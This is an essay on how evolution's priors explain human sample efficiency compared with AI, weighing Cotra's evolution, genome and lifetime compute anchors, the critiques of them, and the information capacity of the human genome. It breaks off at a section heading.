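# Evolved priors and the hidden cost of the brain's learning efficiency

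## The question and the ideas it needs

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are much more sample-efficient than the AI systems of 2026, even in fields where the finished system beats most people. One explanation is that hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the brain a child is born with, while an artificial neural network usually starts from random settings and has to make up the difference with data. If so, what human learning requires includes the evolution that came before birth, and anyone hoping to build a machine that learns from as little data as a person has to ask whether someone must repeat that work. The answer matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, and especially for the idea that cheap AGI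 could arrive suddenly.

### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026) roughly estimates how much more language AI models train on than people take in. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which fits the top of that range, but at ten trillion tokens the ratio is 50,000.

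Patel's other example is driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, whereas Waymo and Tesla have needed enormous amounts of driving data. The 20 hours leave out the 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to steer a body through space. At 16 waking hours a day, that is more than 90,000 hours. Patel counts those years and still puts the teenager ahead by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but does not show the arithmetic, so the figure is best read as a guess.

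The word count has a similar weakness, since children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that including this sensory input would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which shrinks the gap to a factor of roughly 100 to 10,000. But Patel also points out that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is a good argument against the idea that the sheer volume of sensory input explains human intelligence, though it leaves open how much the remaining senses contribute.

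The brain's size might also explain the gap, because bigger networks learn more from each example and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to the training of language models. The formula treats a model's error as a sum of terms, one of which shrinks as the model grows and another as the data grows. An infinitely large model would eliminate only the first of these, and by Patel's calculation it would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. This calculation extends the formula far beyond the models it describes, but if it is even roughly right, size alone does not explain the gap.

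### What a prior saves

A learner's conclusions always depend on something besides the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, but Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, points out that a flexible enough polynomial can fit all four numbers and give 42 next. The data allow both answers, and people favour 10 because they already prefer simple rules. Machine learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, also known as a prior. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) defines an inductive bias as anything other than the data that influences the learner's conclusion.

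The saving is easy to calculate in a toy case. Suppose a learner has to find the one correct rule among 2^30 (about a billion) equally likely rules, using observations that each answer a yes-or-no question. The best such observation eliminates half of the remaining rules, so the learner needs about 30. The same arithmetic explains why six questions are enough to find any whole number from 0 to 63 (2^6 possibilities) in a guessing game from Sutera's lecture slides, *Information theory and coding* (2019). A second learner whose prior leaves only 2^10 (1,024) rules, including the correct one, needs about 10 observations. The prior is worth 20 bits, where a bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

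Real observations rarely split the possibilities so neatly, so real learners need more data. If the correct rule lies outside the 1,024, the second learner will never find it, no matter how much data it gets, while the first eventually will.

So who paid for the other 20 bits? Some earlier process had to separate the 1,024 plausible rules from the other billion. Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, works out how learners can share that cost across related tasks. Baxter's example is face recognition. A network with no relevant prior might need thousands of pictures to learn one person's face. If the learner already knew which network settings correspond to recognising faces at all, a single picture would eliminate almost every other individual, and a few more would finish the job. The learner can acquire that knowledge by working on many faces. For n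 related tasks, the number of examples m that each task needs satisfies

m = O(a + b/n)

where a reflects the difficulty of one task once the shared prior is known, b reflects the difficulty of finding the prior, and O(...) means "at most a fixed multiple of". Ignoring the multiple, and borrowing the toy numbers a = 10 and b = 20, a single task costs 30 examples, each of twenty tasks costs 11, and each of a thousand costs 10.02. (Baxter's more exact result, in bits of information, has a shared term that falls a little more slowly, as log n divided by n.) The 20 never vanishes from the total. It just becomes invisible to anyone who looks at one task. AI companies rely on the same effect: as Patel notes, they can afford absurdly inefficient training because they spread its cost over billions of sessions.

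### Two loops, one inside the other

For a human learner, evolution is the obvious candidate for the earlier process. Evolution and lifetime learning then form two nested loops. In the outer loop, genomes vary, each genome builds an animal, and the animals that leave more offspring pass more copies of their genomes to the next generation. In the inner loop, one brain changes with its own experience, including experience in the womb. What an animal learns does not change the genome it passes on, so learning affects the outer loop only through its effect on reproduction.

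In AI terms, Griffiths says, evolution is equivalent to "pre-training" on a larger data set, and a network trained from a random start has to solve in one step a problem that humans solve in two. Computer simulations confirm that an outer loop, such as evolution, can speed up an inner one, such as learning. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) combined simulated natural selection with ordinary training and produced networks that could quickly reach optimal performance with further training. These networks are far too small to indicate what resources evolution needed to shape brains.

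Two loops are a simplification. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes monkeys that learned an abstract rule over a long period and many sets of objects, after which one exposure to a new set was enough. Those monkeys had a strong prior by the end, and experience had put much of it there. The same goes for the teenager at the wheel. As *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) has it, "one level's innateness is another level's learning". Culture adds a further complication, since teaching and writing give a child better data than the child could collect alone. An evolved prior, then, is only the part that natural selection has placed in the genome, and it can take several forms:

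- Architecture, meaning which parts of the brain connect to which, and to which senses and muscles.
- A learning rule, which determines how connections change with experience.
- Reward: what feels good or bad to the animal, and therefore what it learns to pursue. Young squirrels attend to acorns, human babies to faces and voices.
- A schedule. Human infants reach their milestones in much the same order, and *Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (2019) treats that order as a kind of built-in curriculum.
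- Knowledge in the everyday sense, such as a rat's aversion to the smell of fox urine.

Only the last of these looks like knowledge to an observer. The other four can reduce the data needed for learning by as much or more, even if the newborn animal can't do anything impressive.

### The parts of the brain

Five structures come up repeatedly in arguments about where in the brain the evolved prior is located. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has many functions, including vision, hearing, language and planning. The striatum lies beneath it and helps select actions. According to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, the striatum's main neurons receive the brain's strongest input of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals about reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume and helps make movement accurate. The hypothalamus,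 a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and reproduction. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, arousal and reflexes such as swallowing.

These structures differ in how they are built. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review recent atlases that sort the neurons of the whole mouse brain into types. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but largely repeat the same types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but far more types, many of them found nowhere else. Chen and Macosko take this as a sign of two systems, a "learning subsystem" that grows by copying a module and a "steering subsystem" that grows by adding special-purpose circuits for drives and reflexes. This division of labour is a natural interpretation of the measured cell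 counts, and it follows a scheme that the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had already proposed.

### Three views of what evolution contributed

Hannun (2021) argues in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution rather than childhood. Evolution took nearly four billion years and childhood takes a few, a ratio of about a billion, though Hannun concedes that a year of natural selection and a year of learning are very different kinds of computation. Forecasters who hold the most extreme version of this view use an "evolution anchor", which sets the computation needed for AGI equal to all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Zador similarly argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome, and that the same wiring lets animals learn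 very rapidly.

Byrnes thinks evolution found a learning algorithm simple enough for people to find too. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in 2026, Byrnes argues that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, over 90 percent of the brain by volume, start out useless to the animal and become useful only through lifetime learning. This doesn't by itself make the algorithm simple. Byrnes says that 50,000 different algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch. The claim that the algorithm is simple also depends on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm.

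The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone accepts much of Byrnes's picture but puts more emphasis on the brain's training signals. In *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, he argues that modern AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, and that evolution's less appreciated contribution was the training signals: a large set of innate rewards, and control over when each part of the brain learns from them. Patel also leans toward this view, because the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model's parameters. But Patel adds that even if evolution stands in for an AI system's initial training, any appeal to evolution must still explain why a system that has completed that training needs so many more examples than an educated person to learn another skill.

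### Cost, length and saving

The amount of search needed to find a prior, the prior's length in bits, and the amount of learning it saves are different quantities that are easy to confuse. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a model that shows the difference. Its imaginary organism has 20 possible connections in its brain and a gene for each. A gene can make its connection present, make it absent, or leave it to learning. Exactly one arrangement of the 20 connections improves the organism's chances of reproducing, and an arrangement that is almost right gives no benefit.

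The correct arrangement is 20 bits long, one per connection. An evolutionary search without learning can only try arrangements at random, so it goes through about 2^20 organisms, roughly a million, on average before it finds the right one. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions would have found the same 20 bits. The search needs more trials entirely because of its feedback, which is about a million "no"s and then a "yes".

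Learning lets natural selection favor organisms whose genes specify only part of the right arrangement. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, organisms learn by trying random settings for whatever connections their genes leave open. One with ten genes correct and ten open has 1,024 combinations to try, so it has a fair chance of succeeding within its lifetime and out-reproducing its rivals. Evolution with learning found the arrangement using far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme case, and they say the effect is of little interest if fitness in real evolution already rises gradually as genes get closer to a good solution.

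The number of tries saved isn't proportional to the length either. Fixing one connection correctly always takes one bit, but it spares the organism about half a million random tries when all 20 connections are open and only about one try when a single connection is open. This is also why the simulated genomes were under little pressure to fix the last few connections, which learning could set in a few tries. The scheme assumes that the organism can recognise the good arrangement when it stumbles on it, an ability that Hinton and Nowlan note must have evolved first. This ability is close to what Marblestone means by a training signal.

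The three views of evolution could all be right, because they are mostly about different quantities. Hannun's is about how much search evolution needed to find the prior, Byrnes's is mainly about how long the prior is, and Marblestone's is about which bits save the most learning. A prior could fit on a page and still have taken an astronomical amount of search to find. The size of evolution's search also doesn't determine how much work an engineer would need to find the same prior, since an engineer can get better feedback than whether an organism died or reproduced, and can study a brain that already has the prior.

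## How much computation evolution's search used

Hannun's ratio of a billion to one compares the years evolution took with the years childhood takes. Years are a poor measure of a search, since evolution tries out far more variants in a year with many animals than in a year with few. AI forecasters therefore count computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication in a computer, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second.

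The best-known estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she used comparable quantities from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

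### The evolution anchor

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the rate at which all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment compute.

Time is the easier factor to estimate. Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split off from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. Elsewhere she calls the same period a billion years, which would be 3 × 10^16 seconds. An error of a factor of two or three hardly matters here.

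For the rate, Cotra counts worms. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra allows each worm 10,000 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per connection per second. Taking the middle of the population range, 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each make 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24, which is about the same. But large human populations are very recent, whereas tiny animals have probably always been this numerous, so Cotra lets the worms stand for everything. The result is

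10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The population range alone makes this estimate uncertain by a factor of ten either way. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar count from insects. They multiplied 10^19 insects by 100,000 neurons each, then by ten to include other animals, to get 10^25 neurons. The computation needed to simulate each neuron is much more uncertain. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that lump neurons together might need only 1 FLOP/s per neuron. The choice of model can therefore change the estimate by a factor of about 10^10.

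Their published range of 10^31 to 10^44 is the speed, in FLOP/s, of a computer that replays a billion years of evolution in one year, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's total. Over that year, the computer would perform 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The inputs they list imply a lower end about a thousand times higher, around 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Either way, Cotra's figure is toward the low end.

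### The lifetime and genome anchors

The same method gives a much smaller number for one person. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra calls this the lifetime anchor and doubts that it is enough to train an AI system, partly because babies may come with "baked-in priors" about faces, language and physical objects, which researchers would have to work out how to supply. Her central estimate under this anchor is therefore 10^27 FLOP, and it rises to 10^28 once she discounts amounts companies could already have afforded.

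The estimate for evolution's search, 10^41 FLOP, is 10^17 times the estimate for one human lifetime. It is still far larger when divided among all the people who have ever lived, following the approach in Baxter's formula. The research group Epoch AI puts their number at about 100 billion, which makes each person's share 10^30 FLOP, or a million times the lifetime estimate. Dividing the total among other species as well would reduce that share.

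Cotra's genome anchor is an attempt to better estimate the computation that evolution's search requires. Evolution searched among genomes, which are far smaller than brains, and perhaps engineers could do the same. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra supposes a model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters (adjustable numbers) that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s. She also supposes that judging a change to the model takes as long as judging a change to a genome, so each training example lasts between one and 32 years of simulated experience, typically about five. The total is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, or roughly two such examples per parameter.

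Cotra is sceptical that genome size determines how much training computation a model needs, partly because the mouse genome is about the same size as ours. If it did, a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain should be able to learn how to pick up new video games after about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP of training, which cost around $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models without success.

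| Anchor | Cotra's central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network about as powerful as a brain (three versions) | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The genome and evolution anchors, and the neural-network version that requires the most computation, apply if developers have to train in some ability that evolution optimised for. Cotra's example is sample-efficient learning. A developer who is willing to use more data to train a skill doesn't have to train in that ability.

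In 2020, Cotra estimated an even chance that transformative AI would arrive by about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised that to 60 percent, with a 35 percent chance by 2036. She cited a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a higher chance that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress.

Training runs had passed the raw lifetime figure by 2022, when Google's PaLM language model used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The computation in the largest runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, based on Epoch's data (Alexander 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). Four years of growth from PaLM at that rate would put the largest runs of 2026 at around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 400 human lifetimes. This is an extrapolation, but unless it is too high by a factor of several hundred, AI systems now get more computation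 than a person does and still need far more data.

Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, and Alexander reports that better algorithms have since made each FLOP about three times as useful every year. Over six years that is a factor of roughly 700, so a 2026 training run might be equivalent to 3 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The evolution anchor is still 300 billion times larger.

### What the count leaves out

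Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the corrections that critics had proposed. They also point out that critics tend to confuse how much computation evolution used with how much people would need to produce intelligence by an evolution-like process on computers. Several of the corrections apply only to the second amount.

Evolution did not have to compute its environment, but anyone who reruns it on a computer has to simulate surroundings as well as brains, because what a neuron does depends on what the animal senses. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as the player. He offers two reference points for the computation needed to simulate an environment. The video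 game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer for modelling the atmosphere provides 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Running a single world for 10^16 seconds would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP at Minecraft's rate and 6 × 10^32 at the weather computer's. (Ahuja and Schmidt give a range of 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29.) All of these are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP, but they assume that 10^21 animals can share one fairly crude world. Cotra counts only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm, so if simulating each worm's surroundings takes more than that, the world accounts for most of the computation. A separate copy of Minecraft for every worm would bring the total to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Sempere doesn't claim to know how detailed the world must be, and he suggests that most readers change their forecasts only slightly.

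Estimates for simulating the whole Earth are much larger. Ahuja and Schmidt list one blogger's estimate of 10^60 FLOP for a molecule-by-molecule simulation.

 

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence copies nature closely. They note that AI programs often develop in very abstract worlds, such as games and mathematics.

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the forecaster Ege Erdil calculated the figure of 10^45 from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, converting it to computation at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Brains are far less efficient than that, so Ahuja and Schmidt substitute the efficiency of a human brain and get 6 × 10^40, or 2 × 10^40 with the efficiency of the whole body. They intend these as upper bounds on the computation evolution used, but both are lower than Cotra's estimate of that computation. At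 least one input must therefore be wrong, though a factor of five is a small discrepancy for estimates of this kind.

Jennifer Lin's correction is unquantified but may be the most serious. Lin argues that a rerun of evolution would need a space of possible brain designs comparable to the one evolution searched, and a way to connect each design to its environment through something like senses and muscles. Natural selection had both from the start of the period Cotra counts. The first animals with neurons already had genomes that could encode a body, and some small changes to those genomes produced working animals. Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by Eric Baum that this organisation of the genome is a valuable product of earlier evolution. If so, Cotra's count leaves out some three billion years of relevant evolution among microbes, which even now outnumber insects by more than 10^11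 to one.

More computation won't necessarily fill this gap, because someone has to invent the encoding before the search can begin. Cotra's genome anchor has the same problem. She says researchers would have to learn how the genome directs the brain's development, or find something at least as good without that knowledge.

### Luck, and who is around to notice it

Everything so far assumes that evolution on Earth was a typical attempt at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask how anyone could know this. Intelligence might be easy to evolve, so that most planets with life end up with something like humans, or it might take so much luck that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because nobody exists on the planets where it failed to report the failure. This is called an observation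 selection effect.

The effect matters because 10^41 FLOP is the computation for one attempt. If only a fraction p of attempts succeed, repeating evolution until it works takes 10^41/p FLOP on average. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil corrects for this by up to six orders of magnitude. The upper end of that correction raises the estimate to 10^47 FLOP and corresponds to success on one planet in a million. The argument provides no reason to cap the correction at a factor of a million.

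Philosophers disagree about what we should infer from our own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom use an example to work through the two leading answers. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, if it lands heads, or a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000, if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and you have to work out how the coin landed.

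Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms given heads, but had only a 1 percent chance given tails, so heads now has a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which cancels the evidence from the room number and returns the probability of heads to 50 percent.

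Under the Self-Indication Assumption, intelligence is 10^1000 times as likely to be easy to evolve as hard to evolve, because there would be 10^1000 times as many observers like us if it were easy. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh this. But the same assumption implies that anyone who gives even the slightest credence to an infinite universe full of observers like themselves should be certain that they live in one. Although Shulman and Bostrom allow that some people will accept such consequences, it still seems unwise to base an estimate of evolution's computation on this assumption.

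Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from things that observers could have existed without. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets with observers and that it evolves on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second view 100 times as likely as the first, because people could have evolved on a planet without it.

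Clever animals outside the human line are evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line leading to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our existence didn't depend on either animal becoming clever, so getting from a very simple nervous system to flexible learning probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

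This leaves luck three places to hide:

- Crows and octopuses may run on algorithms that cannot be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects.
- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Nervous systems evolved only once, by Shulman and Bostrom's account, and that ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes are a warning here: they look like a case of repeated invention, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.
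- No other lineage has reached human level. That is weak evidence of difficulty, since the first species to get there may prevent others from following, but it means convergence can't vouch for the last stretch.

The timing of human evolution gives a little evidence about the last stretch. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes a million years opens about as quickly as one that normally takes ten hours, since both had to open within the hour. The time left over at the end also tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth probably had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when humans appeared,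 which suggests there weren't very many hard steps. With seven, only 21 percent of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did.

Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But one would be enough to invalidate the estimate. The essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how it might have happened. A crucial and very improbable component could have appeared by luck and replaced a cruder one, in a brain whose other parts had already evolved to work with something similar.

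An engineer can ignore any luck involved in the origin of life or of complex cells, because computers don't need either. Luck in the evolution of the first nervous systems or in the final step to humans would matter, and octopuses and crows provide little evidence about how much luck those steps took.

### An estimate or an upper bound?

The 10^41 figure is an estimate of how much computing nervous systems have done, with an error of several orders of magnitude. It is at best an upper bound on how much computing engineers would have to use, and there are good reasons to think they would need far less.

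Most of the computation the anchor counts was not useful search. A worm's neurons work throughout its life to keep it fed and out of danger, but selection acts only on the number of offspring it leaves, which carries very little information. Most of those worms also belonged to lineages that stayed worms. The human line accounts for almost none of the total. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million. Even if that many ancestors had been alive throughout the past six million years, each with a modern brain, they would have performed only 2 × 10^36 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the anchor.

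Selection also wasn't specifically for intelligence. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and it is of little benefit to an animal that will probably die young. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Cotra adds that population sizes were set by ecology, not by what would make the search efficient, and that survival is a noisy test which engineers could replace with a cleaner one. Shulman and Bostrom expect that fixing such inefficiencies would save a lot of computation, but they don't estimate whether the savings would be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

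Cotra uses AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, to show how much less computation engineers can need than evolution did. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than evolution used in one second by her estimate. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison is a bit unfair, because StarCraft is a narrow task and an animal has to do everything. Still, the gap is so wide that some of it must reflect better search. Ahuja and Schmidt report that, for similar reasons, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn would reduce the anchor's weight from 10 percent to 3. Since this anchor assumes the most computation, lowering its weight brings the forecast date of transformative AI closer.

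The bound can also fail. Cotra gives a 10 percent probability that even the evolution anchor would not be enough computation with 2020 methods, and says 25 percent would be defensible. It could fail because of bad luck with hard steps, an environment that takes a great deal of computation to simulate, or a missing encoding. Using less computation on worms would not help if the encoding were missing.

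### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the whole exercise is a mistake, because the computation needed to build AGI depends on how much the builders know about cognition, and nobody knows how the two are related. His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected computers to reach that speed, and therefore human-level AI, around 2010. Computers reached that speed in 2008 without achieving human-level AI.

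Yudkowsky also parodies the argument, in a passage quoted in *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022). The parody says that a brain runs on about 20 watts, so we should expect AGI once computers can draw 20 watts. Everyone can see the mistake because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thinks the comparison seems reasonable only because we don't know the details. Applied to evolution, his objection is that natural selection among worms is so different from researchers designing software that how much computation one used is no guide to how much the other needs.

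Alexander collects several replies from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Carl Shulman argued that hardware has driven more of AI's progress than human ingenuity has, partly because researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether this meant that old methods could match new ones if given more computation, which seems plainly false for 1960s chatbots and GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm benefits from extra computation only up to a point, and that new algorithms mostly raise that point. Kosoy observed that on this view biological figures do work as upper bounds, because if researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever hardware they have, they will match biology by the time they have as much computation as it used. But she was suspicious of the assumption that performance rises smoothly across very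 different algorithms.

According to Paul Christiano, modern software would have let a program win the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. But no realistic amount of hardware would make the 1995 software play as well as 2015 software.

Yudkowsky's objection is strong against treating 10^41 as a prediction but weaker against treating it as an upper bound. Old chess software stops improving at some point, but natural selection, also an old algorithm, produced human intelligence at least once. A builder who understood nothing about cognition could in principle fall back on it. Whether that worked would depend on the luck, environment and encoding discussed above, none of which concerns how brains and chips differ.

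Progress since 2020 has not settled the dispute. In early 2026 Alexander judged that Cotra had been right to expect steady gains from computation, without the change of paradigm that Yudkowsky anticipated, and that Yudkowsky had been right that her dates were too late. Her main error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the real figure was closer to 200 percent. The evolution anchor played almost no part in these results, and Alexander finds that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network and tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the forecast. When Yudkowsky reluctantly suggests a biological comparison for training, he places the computation needed somewhere between that of a childhood and that of the whole of evolution, and expects new methods to move it toward the childhood end.

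## How much information the genome can hold and how it got there

The 10^41 figure measures the computation in evolution's search, not how much the search found. Anything the search found had to fit in the genome.

### Counting the genome

Human DNA is a chain of about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of one of four kinds. Choosing among four options takes two bits, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, apparently by counting one byte per base pair, though a byte has room for four. (Each person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical and the second adds little.)

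Much of the genome probably does nothing useful. Patel puts the part that codes for proteins at 1 to 2 percent, or 8 to 16 megabytes. Readers of *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, a reply to Patel on the forum LessWrong, offered two broader measures. About 8.2 percent of the genome, or 64 megabytes, is conserved, meaning that it has changed little across mammals, presumably because changes there do harm. ENCODE, a project that catalogued biochemical activity along the genome, found such activity in about 80 percent of it, or 620 megabytes. But *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that a stretch of DNA can take part in a biochemical process without selection having shaped it much. The conserved fraction is therefore the better guide to how much information selection put in the genome. Its 64 megabytes are close to the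 75 to 115 megabytes given in *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022), and some of that information concerns organs other than the brain.

The figure of 7.5 megabytes cited in Yudkowsky's debates about AI comes from a rougher version of the same calculation. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky starts from 750 megabytes and supposes that 90 percent is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain. Both percentages are guesses. A tenth of the DNA that ENCODE counts as functional would be about 60 megabytes, and a tenth of the protein-coding DNA would be about 1. Yudkowsky argues that human social instincts have to fit into the 7.5 megabytes, which natural selection built up one random mutation at a time. He therefore doesn't expect ordinary training of a giant neural network to reproduce them. One reader asked what would change if the number were 75 or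 750 megabytes.

Even at full capacity, the genome is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. Zador counts 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synaptic connections. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection goes would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or 460 terabytes. That is 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome and 60 million times Yudkowsky's figure of 7.5 megabytes. The list could be shorter, because neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. A reader of the LessWrong post allows four bits for choosing a neighbour and four for the strength of the connection, which reduces the total to 100 terabytes, still 130,000 times the genome's capacity.

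Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't affect very small animals. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that a table of every possible connection among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold 200 million bits.

### Recipes and wiring lists

A human genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, but it can contain rules that produce them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. Short programs can also produce long, complicated outputs. One reader of the LessWrong post gives the example of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, that has only five internal states and runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

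A genome of n bits can take at most 2^n forms, so in a given environment it can produce at most 2^n different brains, however large each brain is. Evolution could select only from the very small fraction of conceivable wiring diagrams that a short set of instructions can generate.

*Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* argues that this is hardly a constraint, because a genome works like a program that can use everything in the environment as its software library. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, every child ends up with a detailed concept of a bear, though no gene describes one. This seems right as an account of development, but the details of the bear reach the child through the eyes as data, so they are part of lifetime learning. Only the tendency to look where parents point could be an evolved prior and so help explain why people need less data than machines.

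DNA also needs a working cell to build anything, and a human embryo needs a womb. These may hold information that the count leaves out, but the mother's genome contains the instructions for most of that machinery. To close the gap, the rest would have to include hundreds of terabytes about which neurons connect to which, and it is hard to see where an egg would store them.

### Does junk DNA show that there was room to spare?

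The human genome could have been much bigger. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large, and *Information Theory of Genomes* cites the long stretches of junk in large genomes as a sign that they are far from full. There was room to store more knowledge in DNA if doing so had been an advantage, so it seems odd to say that a shortage of space shaped the brain.

Useful information is harder for a genome to keep than junk, because every generation copies its DNA with errors. Errors in junk are harmless, so junk is very easy to keep. Errors in useful DNA build up unless their carriers leave fewer offspring, so selection has to keep working just to preserve what is already there. New information is also hard to add, since it has to arrive through mutation and selection.

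### How fast selection can add information

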